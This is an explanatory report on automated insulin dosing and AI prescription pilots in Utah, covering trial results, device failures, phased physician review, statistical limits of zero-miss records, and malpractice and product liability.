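ADVICE4U was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested only whether the software did worse than the physicians by more than a preset margin, and the software did not. NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020) adds that HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past few months, fell by 0.32 percentage points with the software and 0.19 with the physicians. The three severe events in the physician group are too few to show that the software was safer. A charity paid for the trial through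 the software's manufacturer.

Matching physicians is also a loose standard, because physicians disagree. Nimri, Oron and Muller, in *Adjustment of Insulin Pump Settings in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, found considerable differences between physicians who recommended pump settings from the same kind of data. Their proposed changes to the basal rate differed in size by 17% on average between physicians, and by about 12% between the software and the physicians. The software's advice therefore seems about as good as a specialist's, which would be valuable where specialists are scarce. But the young people in ADVICE4U spent half the day outside the target range with either kind of advice.

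The loop added 11 percentage points to time in range after adjustment (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day. It also cut time below 70 mg/dL by 13 minutes a day, so the improvement did not come from giving more insulin and accepting more lows. Brown and colleagues note that the control group's pumps could not suspend insulin in anticipation of a low, as some newer pumps can, so the comparison probably overstates the loop's advantage on lows somewhat.

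The 71% and 50.2% are not a fair comparison of deciding and advising, because the people in ADVICE4U were younger and the two trials had different comparison groups. Still, the loop adjusts insulin about 6,000 times in the three weeks between two sets of recommendations, and fixed pump settings cannot respond to what someone ate the night before.

More frequent dosing advice has not clearly worked better. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, describes a three-month trial in which real-time dosing advice for people who inject insulin made no significant difference to time in range. In a trial of another tool, ABC4D, people accepted 78.7% of its personalised meal doses but 93.5% of those from a standard calculator, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Their glucose did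 not improve either. They may have rejected good advice or sensibly refused doses that seemed too large. The trial analysed only 33 people and does not establish which, but it shows that patients do not accept every dose the software recommends.

### Loops that need no meal announcement

A closed loop has to detect any meal the user doesn't announce. The simplest programs register a meal when glucose keeps rising faster than a set rate, while some machine-learning programs also use signals such as wrist movement. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026) reviewed 69 studies of such algorithms in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. Median sensitivity was 88% and median precision, or positive predictive value, was 93%. For someone who eats 21 meals a week, that would mean two or three missed meals and one or two false detections. False detections are more dangerous because the loop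 may then give insulin for a meal the person didn't eat. Detection took 25 to 40 minutes. Many of the studies used simulated patients.

Recent trials in real patients are small but fairly encouraging:

| Trial | Participants | Time in range with announcements | Time in range without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas4ALL | 16 adolescents, three days per mode | 80% to 83% across all modes | 80% to 83% across all modes |
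| CLOSE-IT | 73 adults, 12 weeks | 69% | 66% |
| MiniMed Vivera | 24 adults, three weeks per phase | 82.3% | 73.8% |

The first two used open-source software that people with diabetes and their families helped to develop. In CLOSE-IT, everyone used the system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and then the researchers randomly assigned half of them to stop announcing meals. Adjusted time in range was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements (95% confidence interval, 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher). This met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority, but the lower end of the interval would mean about an hour and a half less in range each day.

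Vivera's users spent about two hours less per day in range when they stopped announcing meals. In a third phase, when announcing meals was optional, they spent 76.7% of the time in range. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% throughout, so not announcing meals mostly led to high glucose, which is less immediately dangerous than low glucose. These participants already had tightly controlled diabetes, with about 83% of time in range on their previous system. People who often forget their meal doses could gain time in range from using Vivera without announcements, but the trial included too few of them to tell.

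MedTech Dive reports that Insulet aims to launch a fully closed-loop system in 2028 and that Tandem, which makes Control-IQ, plans to submit its own to the FDA in 2027. In November 2026, MiniMed (2026) still described its fully closed loop as investigational.

### Why automatic dosing is tolerable

Regulators don't require a person to approve every dose a closed loop gives, although insulin is dangerous and the expected harm might seem to justify it. This is partly because the loop divides one risky decision into many small ones. A loop that gives 0.3 units too much detects that glucose is starting to fall and can withhold the next doses, whereas a doctor who raises the basal rate by too much may not find out until the next appointment.

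The steps are only partly reversible, because a pump can stop delivering insulin but can't take back what is already under the skin. An ordinary loop also can't raise glucose quickly, so the patient has to eat sugar. This is why hard maximums on insulin matter more than minimums, and why a loop can safely react late to a high reading but not to a low one. Some developers are working on loops that also deliver a second hormone, which could correct lows.

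The loop also gets feedback sooner than the eye-screening software, whose missed cases go undetected until the next examination, and sooner than automated prescribing, where a wrong drug may do harm for weeks before anyone measures its effect. The patient can take back control. If the automatic mode stops, a pump that still has power and is programmed with the patient's usual basal rate can continue at that rate. Some systems also let the patient adjust the algorithm without turning it off. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes the optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" settings that make the algorithm more or less aggressive in CamAPS HX, a system that needs no meal announcements.

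### Failures of the sensor, the tube and the automatic mode

All of these safeguards work only if the readings are roughly right and the insulin reaches the patient. Lal and colleagues stress that a loop depends entirely on accurate sensor data, a stable connection to the pump and an intact infusion site. If a sensor needs replacing just as glucose is rising after a meal, the loop has no readings to act on.

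Feedback can even mislead when the tube or needle fails. The sensor shows rising glucose and the software increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. Such a failure caused the only case of ketoacidosis in the trial by Brown and colleagues. Five other trials listed in *Closed-loop systems* recorded four cases of ketoacidosis with a loop and none in the comparison groups, while severe lows were about equally common, with seven in the loop groups and six in the comparison groups. These numbers are too small to prove that loops cause ketoacidosis, and researchers may monitor an experimental pump more closely than a patient's own. Still, the remaining danger seems to come as much from the tube and needle as from the algorithm.

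In March 2019, Brown and colleagues suspended the closed loop because a software error sometimes stopped insulin delivery for up to several hours or caused a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. The error caused no serious adverse events. It affected 33 patients, who went back to controlling their pumps themselves for a median of 14 days until an update arrived.

Shorter interruptions are routine. Among more than 9,000 people in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, the median time in automatic mode was 94%, which leaves nearly an hour and a half a day without it. That time can be dangerous: in a trial of a fully closed loop in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, the only severe low during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. A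 comparison that counts only the hours when the loop is working would miss such events. Brown and colleagues counted all hours, including the weeks of suspension, so their result is a fair estimate of the whole system's effect on patients.

### The 2024 recall

The largest failure began in Tandem's t:connect phone app, which lets users view data from the t:slim X2 pump and control some of its functions but does not calculate doses. Version 2.7 for iPhones, released on 12 February 2024, could crash, and the phone would then restart it automatically. The repeated restarts caused enough Bluetooth traffic to drain the pump's battery. A pump with an empty battery delivers no insulin, so the user loses basal insulin as well as closed-loop control.

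FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* places the recall of 85,863 devices in the United States in the most serious class, and lists 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024. 24x7's *Tandem Diabetes Care update insulin pump battery recall* gives a later company count of 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. The counts probably differ because the first includes unconfirmed reports. Even the higher figure is about one injury per 380 devices, though people may not have reported every episode of high glucose.

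Tandem told users to install version 2.7.1 of the app, but in August it warned that some pumps were still losing charge, and it released another fix on 20 August. Even a thorough test of the dosing algorithm would not have found the fault, because it was in the app, which was outside the control cycle but could still stop the cycle at its last stage.

### A supervisor who may be asleep

Tandem also asked users to make sure the pump was at or near full charge before going to sleep. A sleeping user may not hear a low-battery alert.

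A clinician supervises hospital software, at least nominally, but a closed loop is supervised by the patient, or by a parent if the patient is a child. Brown and colleagues ran their trial without remote monitoring, to reflect ordinary use, so nobody else was watching the readings as they came in. Clinic staff reviewed the data afterward, at visits and during phone calls, when they could correct a bad setting but it was too late to stop a bad dose.

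The loop helped most at night, when the patient's supervision was weakest. Between midnight and 6 a.m., people with the loop spent 76% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 59% in the control group. During the day, they spent 70% of the time in range, compared with 59%. The software's task is easier at night because there are no meals, and a sleeping person without the loop makes no adjustments. Requiring approval for each dose would remove much of this benefit, because it would either wake the patient several times a night or leave their glucose high until morning.

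A sleeping patient can still be part of the safety system if an alarm wakes him and he knows what to do. He may have to recognise a blocked tube, check his ketones and inject insulin by hand. The lumberjack effect predicts that the more the loop has been doing, the worse he will handle this. The trials did not test this prediction directly, but the 33 patients who lost their loop in 2019 managed without it for weeks, which is mildly reassuring. However, half the people in that group had lived with diabetes for 17 years or more, and they had used the loop for only a few months.

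Someone who starts on a loop soon after diagnosis will have less experience of dosing by hand. A hybrid loop preserves part of the skill because its user estimates carbohydrates several times a day, but a loop without meal announcements removes that practice. Vivera also starts from a person's total daily dose alone, without the period of manual use that MiniMed's current system requires. This makes it easier to begin, but the user may never learn the basal rates and meal ratios needed to manage a day by hand. In its notice, the FDA advises pump users always to carry backup insulin supplies, but these are of limited use to someone who doesn't know how much to inject.

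## AI prescribing in Utah

Software that renews prescriptions lacks the quick feedback of an insulin loop. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has offered automated renewals to people in Utah. The state has suspended some licensing rules for the company while state officials study the results. Under their agreement, physicians check fewer of the software's decisions as evidence accumulates, so the software is meant to move from advising to deciding.

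### One renewal, step by step

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the procedure for patients who have no refills left. A woman who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, for example, creates an account and verifies her identity through an outside service. She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug, the dose and the name on it. The software also checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over the case.

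The software next asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. She can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

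| Stage | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Reads the label, fetches the dispensing record and questions the patient |
| Information analysis | Looks for interactions, side effects and changes in the patient's condition |
| Decision selection | Chooses between renewing the drug and escalating to a physician |
| Action implementation | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy |

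The signed agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including heart drugs, antidepressants, birth control, inhalers and eye drops. The state has since removed two, flecainide (for irregular heart rhythms) and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The list has no injectables or controlled substances (drugs with extra legal restrictions because people may misuse them).

### Three phases of review

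The agreement withdraws human review in three steps. The levels in the table are approximate positions on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Phase | Review by physicians | Original length | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior: they approve every renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | 5 |
| 2 | Retrospective: they check every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 7 |
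| 3 | Sampled: they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Rest of the pilot | 8 |

From Phase 2 on, the patient gets the drug unless somebody intervenes.

The state later changed the condition for leaving Phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pharmacies now have to fill 250 prescriptions within a medication group before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, requests from 250 patients, mostly for cholesterol tablets, could have ended prior review for blood thinners too. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine leave Phase 1.

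The agreement also names measures for judging each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum value for any of them.

### Which phase has Doctronic reached?

Much of the publicity describes Phase 3 as if it had already begun. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the pilot as a test of "autonomous AI". Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported in July that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also describes the company's authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop".

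But state officials wrote in April that a physician was approving every renewal before the pharmacy received it. About seven months into the pilot, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, confirmed in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were still in the loop, although the AI was "doing all the work". In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor's approval as necessary for every renewal. The pilot therefore seems to have spent its whole first year in Phase 1, without the autonomous renewals that the agreement would allow later.

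Low demand may be part of the reason. Nonalgorithmic cites company data, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, that show 2,317 refill requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. "Completed" presumably means the AI took the request as far as a renewal, which a physician then approved. If so, at most two medication groups could have reached 250 such renewals by the end of September.

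The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open to patients in November, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

### What the reviewing physicians disagreed about

In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software escalated the other 28%, and physicians thought 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

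| Software's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Physicians thus declined to approve a recommended renewal in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in these cases they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the drug was still suitable. So most of the disagreement was over information acquisition. The physicians thought the software had too few facts, not that it had reasoned badly from the ones it had.

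A second physician reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the software's recommendation. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal. For the other 3%, or about 22 of every 1,000 requests, neither would renew the drug on the information available.

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer procedure would also send some of the 655 approved renewals to a second physician, who might want a laboratory result for some of them. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. If that is the same figure, the claim overstates the result, because a single reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time.

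Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

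This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so they could miss a symptom that nobody had asked about, as could the physicians who reviewed AMIE's interviews. They may also have accepted recommendations too readily, as doctors did in the trials of language-model advice.

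*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a good result if physicians' judgement is the standard. But if two physicians often differ over the same renewal, agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the renewal was right. The state has begun an independent evaluation of the data.

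Doctronic's application cited a much higher figure, a 99.2% match between its AI's treatment plans and clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and it covered a different task. Urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, while a renewal requires deciding whether an old treatment still suits the patient. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same visits, so either the treatment often didn't depend on the diagnosis or the study's standard for matching plans was rather loose. The 91% from the pilot is more relevant, despite its weaknesses.

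The overly cautious escalations could also become a safety problem, depending on how the company responds. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The office welcomed the caution and wrote in the data sheet that it was in no hurry to see it reduced. Tuning would save patients some unnecessary delay, but it would probably also let through some renewals that the software now escalates. Physicians' approvals of the more cautious version would then be weaker evidence for the new one.

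### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot to be suspended immediately in a letter of 20 April. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, since someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

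The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the Board to examine the data and future proposals. They also pointed out that the Board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

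The reply deals well with the danger in April but barely covers what would happen once prior review ended. The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised that point in a letter to the Board's chair, arguing that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe to use independently. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

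The most detailed answer to the critics is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. It concerns health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function, her blood pressure, or a hospital doctor's decision last week to stop one of the drugs. The office considered three options:

- Require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record, or to give her a free video visit with a clinician.
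- Recommend one or the other, and record the reason if she declines both.
- Change nothing.

It chose the second, arguing mainly that ordinary care often does no better. Clinicians in busy practices approve refills from a queue with little review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule would also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may have the most to gain.

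That is a fair reason not to require the software to be perfect. But the office conceded that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, while the software can do neither. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic disease, the pilot's focus. An emergency refill is meant to cover a gap, whereas Doctronic can renew the same drug several times before the patient has to see a clinician.

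The memorandum is also somewhat inconsistent. The office defended its choice partly on the grounds that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. A few pages later it proposed new safeguards for drugs still on the list, several of which depend on laboratory results:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding before every refill and escalate any positive answer; require current laboratory values and regular physician visits |
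| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew short courses automatically; require regular visits for long-term prednisone |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at about three months |

These proposals incorporate much of the Board's argument by making renewal of these drugs depend on the kind of reassessment the Board had asked for. The office has since confirmed that it removed flecainide and butalbital. Its slides for the Board also list better requirements for health records and a clearer process for certain drugs, but give no details. A Board working group now meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals before approval.

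Neither side has shown how the pilot affects patients' health. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Some presumably stopped because renewing was too much trouble, but the estimate doesn't show how many deaths a $4 renewal would prevent. The office acknowledged on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. The agreement doesn't require a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so even the later results may be hard to interpret.

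### First prescriptions for acne

Doctronic renews drugs that a human chose after examining the patient. Since 5 October 2026, software from Nolla Health, a New York company, has been able to make that initial decision in place of a human, by diagnosing acne in adults in Utah and selecting their first prescription.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes software that prescribes acne treatments. The patient scans her face with a phone and enters her medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, weighs the score against her history, chooses one of eight creams or gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Like Doctronic's software, it automates all four stages, but it chooses among treatments, while Doctronic's decides whether to continue an existing one.

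To limit possible harm, the state allows the software to prescribe only low-risk topical medicines, according to the office's FAQ. The software must block or escalate cases with *hard stops*, such as severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding or an age under 18. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrong blood thinner, so the state can reasonably let software prescribe acne creams before it allows stronger drugs.

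Human review again declines in three steps:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | At least the first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it |
| Retrospective | Next 400 | A physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the software has sent them |
| Sampled | All later patients | A physician checks at least 10% each month |

The first stage lasts four weeks. It involves two physicians, according to the office's FAQ and The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, which cites the agreement. HealthDay mentions only one. The Board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. It had no such role when Doctronic started.

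To leave the first stage, the software must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops. Under the office's policy, missing the target stops the pilot from advancing rather than just extending the schedule.

### What zero misses prove

A record without misses is less informative than it sounds, because a rare error may simply not have occurred yet. If the software misses a hard stop in a share *p* of all patients, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* patients is

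(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true miss rate were 3%, the chance of no misses among 100 patients would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate much above 3% would probably have produced at least one miss, but a rate of 3% or less is compatible with the result. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, by which the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* after zero events in *n* cases, with 95% confidence.

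| Patients without a miss | True rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After Nolla's first 100 patients, the software could still be missing a hard stop in as many as one in 33 patients. After the 500 patients in the first two stages, the limit would be one in 167. According to the FAQ, advancing requires a clean record over "hundreds of cases", which would be stricter than 100 patients but would still leave a limit of around 1%.

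Even this calculation is too generous, because the software can miss a hard stop only in a patient who has one. If one patient in ten does, a sample of 100 includes only ten patients in whom a miss is possible. If the software misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be about a quarter. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every miss. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, the software and both physicians will probably approve the prescription, and no miss will be recorded.

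The 95% agreement rate is also imprecise because the sample is small. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

Sampling is even less effective at finding rare errors. Suppose Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. A physician who checks 50 a month would find such a mistake about once every 20 months, and ten patients would have received one by then. Nolla's agreement runs for one year, though the state can renew it. A monthly sample can show that the software has become much worse in general, but the state has to depend on patients and pharmacists to report harm from rare errors. If they report a severe event, the company must inform the state within 24 hours and return to prior review of every prescription.

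An upper limit of 3% on the rate of serious errors may be acceptable for an acne cream, where the usual harm is irritated skin, so the state may not have needed to require 3,000 patients before letting software choose one. The same evidence would be much too weak for apixaban, where a missed sign of bleeding could be fatal. Doctronic's rule of 250 prescriptions per group would give a limit of 1.2% even if physicians found no serious errors. The rule is the same for every group, although an error can do much more harm in some groups than in others.

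### Legion Health and August AI

Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for long-term psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its comparison of the two programmes that the software may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. The software must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

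Legion's agreement, unlike Doctronic's, sets numerical targets. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions (at most four disagreements) and then with more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would have met the first target.

If two physicians reviewing Doctronic's cases agree with each other only about as often as they agree with the software, an excellent human doctor might not meet the 98% target either. Legion's drug list is much narrower, so disagreement may be rarer there. But a physician employed by the company will know that a handful of objections can hold up the whole pilot, which gives them a reason to approve doubtful cases. Having an outside physician review some of the cases would reduce that incentive.

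August AI has approval to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written permission from regulators before it can reduce human oversight.

### What the state waives

Utah's licensing division has promised not to enforce certain existing rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Utah has not passed a law that lets software prescribe. The promise covers the ban on unlicensed practice and parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The state can end the arrangement at any time, for any reason, and the rules then apply as before.

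The promise also covers some of Doctronic's clinicians. Under the signed agreement, the division will not pursue a clinician for unprofessional conduct if her only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber and she had no direct contact with the patient. In Phase 3 she may never have seen the case, and the licensing system would then have little power over her. Yet the office presents the licensed physician's name on every prescription as proof that an accountable practitioner stands behind each order, and its FAQ describes the licensing standards for these professionals as unchanged.

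The agreement leaves all of an injured patient's legal remedies in place and obliges Doctronic to cover any claims against the state offices that arise from the company's work. In its May memorandum, however, the office found that Doctronic's terms of service contained a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", a denial that any doctor–patient relationship exists, and a cap on damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and stopping the other two from applying to renewals. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

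Before enrolling a patient, companies must also carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the risks of AI, or insure themselves. This rule appears in the FAQ but not among the obligations in the agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025, so the state may have added it later. The option to self-insure weakens the rule, because an injured patient's compensation then depends on what the company can pay, and the FAQ gives no minimum amount.

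Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, wrote in JAMA Health Forum that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The state lists her as an adviser on healthcare AI. The changes to the terms of service partly address her first criticism, but no agreement settles what a patient would have to prove against Doctronic, which is a question of liability law.

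### The unsettled federal position

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the office accepts that its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority over medical devices. The federal exemption for decision support covers software that helps health professionals. A program that questions patients and sends their prescriptions to the pharmacy would seem to fall outside that exemption, at least once physicians stop approving each case.

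Federal policy could also hinder or help AI prescribing. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, suggests that a presidential order against a patchwork of state AI rules may bring programmes like Utah's under scrutiny. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would instead let AI prescribe approved drugs within federal limits, but only if state law authorises the software to prescribe the drug. It is doubtful that Utah's arrangement would meet this condition, because a temporary promise not to enforce a licensing law is not a law that grants permission.

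## Liability when AI advises and when it decides

Suppose a man with diabetes has retinopathy that needs treatment. In one case, an optometrist examines photographs of his retina with the help of software. She notices a few small spots, but the software reports no disease, so she tells him to come back in a year. In the other, the software alone analyzes the photographs and reports no disease, and his family doctor passes on the result. In both cases, he loses much of the sight in one eye within the year.

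The software made the same mistake both times, but the law may treat the two cases differently. He could sue the clinician, the clinic or the developer, and his chances against each depend partly on who was supposed to make the decision.

### Negligence and product liability

*Negligence* is carelessness that causes harm. To win a negligence suit in the United States, a patient must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused injury. Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done with the resources available.

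Under strict *product liability*, the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the seller took every possible care. The defect can be in the design, the manufacture of a particular item, or the instructions and warnings.

Under either theory the man has to prove causation. Retinopathy might have damaged his eye even with treatment, so he must show that a referral would probably have saved his sight.

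### Whom the patient can sue

| Defendant | The optometrist accepted wrong advice | The software decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Liable if a competent optometrist would have acted on the spots | Probably not liable for leaving the photographs unread, but could be liable for ignoring symptoms or testing an unsuitable patient |
| Clinic or hospital | Liable for an employee's negligence, and perhaps for choosing poor software | Liable only if it chose, installed or monitored the software carelessly |
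| Developer | Can argue that a professional made the decision | Can argue that the error was within the accuracy it had stated |

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for their negligence if it presented them as its own staff and the patient relied on that. When software decides alone, there may be no negligent employee whose liability could pass to the clinic.

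The man would then have to show that the clinic itself was careless. Hospitals must check doctors' competence before letting them practise and periodically afterwards, and he could argue that they owe patients similar checks on software. US courts have not settled whether they do. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that a doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants, partly because such a duty might only duplicate the FDA's work with less data. This concern is weaker for AI, because only local data can show how a product such as the sepsis model performs at a given hospital.

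Suing the developer is difficult for other reasons. US courts have mostly declined to apply product liability to healthcare software, because they regarded it as a service that informs a doctor who then decides. This reasoning fits the first clinic but not the second, where no professional judged the photographs.

Federal law can also block such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA checks a device's equivalence to an older one more than its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred state-law claims over the safety of a catheter that had premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices came through 510(k), so federal law gives their developers little protection from these claims. The Court has not ruled on devices authorised through the De Novo route,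 which IDx-DR used.

Even without that obstacle, a missed case does not prove a defect, because IDx-DR misses some cases even when it works as described. The man might have to show that a better design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate. The developer's promise to assume liability in the clinician's place does not remove that problem. He could therefore lose his sight because of a wrong decision even though no one was negligent and he cannot prove a defect.

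### Following or rejecting advice

In *Potential liability for physicians using artificial intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analysed how malpractice law would treat a doctor who receives treatment advice from AI. The advice may be right or wrong, it may recommend standard or non-standard care, and the doctor may follow or reject it. This gives eight scenarios. In four of them the patient gets the right treatment, and without an injury there is no claim. These are the other four:

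| AI recommends | Doctor's response | Treatment given | Liability for the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, wrongly | Follows | Standard | Unlikely |
| Standard care, rightly | Rejects | Non-standard | Likely |
| Non-standard care, wrongly | Follows | Non-standard | Likely |
| Non-standard care, rightly | Rejects | Standard | Unlikely |

The last column depends only on the treatment given. A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability even if she rejected correct advice, while one who departs from standard care is exposed even if she followed the software's advice. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the analysis as concluding that the safest use of AI is as a "confirmatory tool". Doctors therefore have a legal reason to ignore the software where it could improve on standard care.

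The standard of care can change. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting it. One reason is that malpractice law often protects doctors who follow a respectable minority's practice, even if that practice is old-fashioned.

The analysis fits the choice of a drug better than the reading of an image, because the optometrist was not choosing between a standard and a non-standard treatment. She had to read the photographs competently, and relying on the software would excuse her only if a competent optometrist who saw the same spots would also have trusted it.

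### Cases and statutes by late 2026

No US court appears to have ruled directly on how AI changes the standard of care. In Medical Economics (2025), Gerke said that physicians and hospitals bore the burden of liability under the law at the time, though contracts with vendors can shift some of it. Her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. Most accepted that they were still ultimately responsible, and they did not yet consider AI part of the standard of care.

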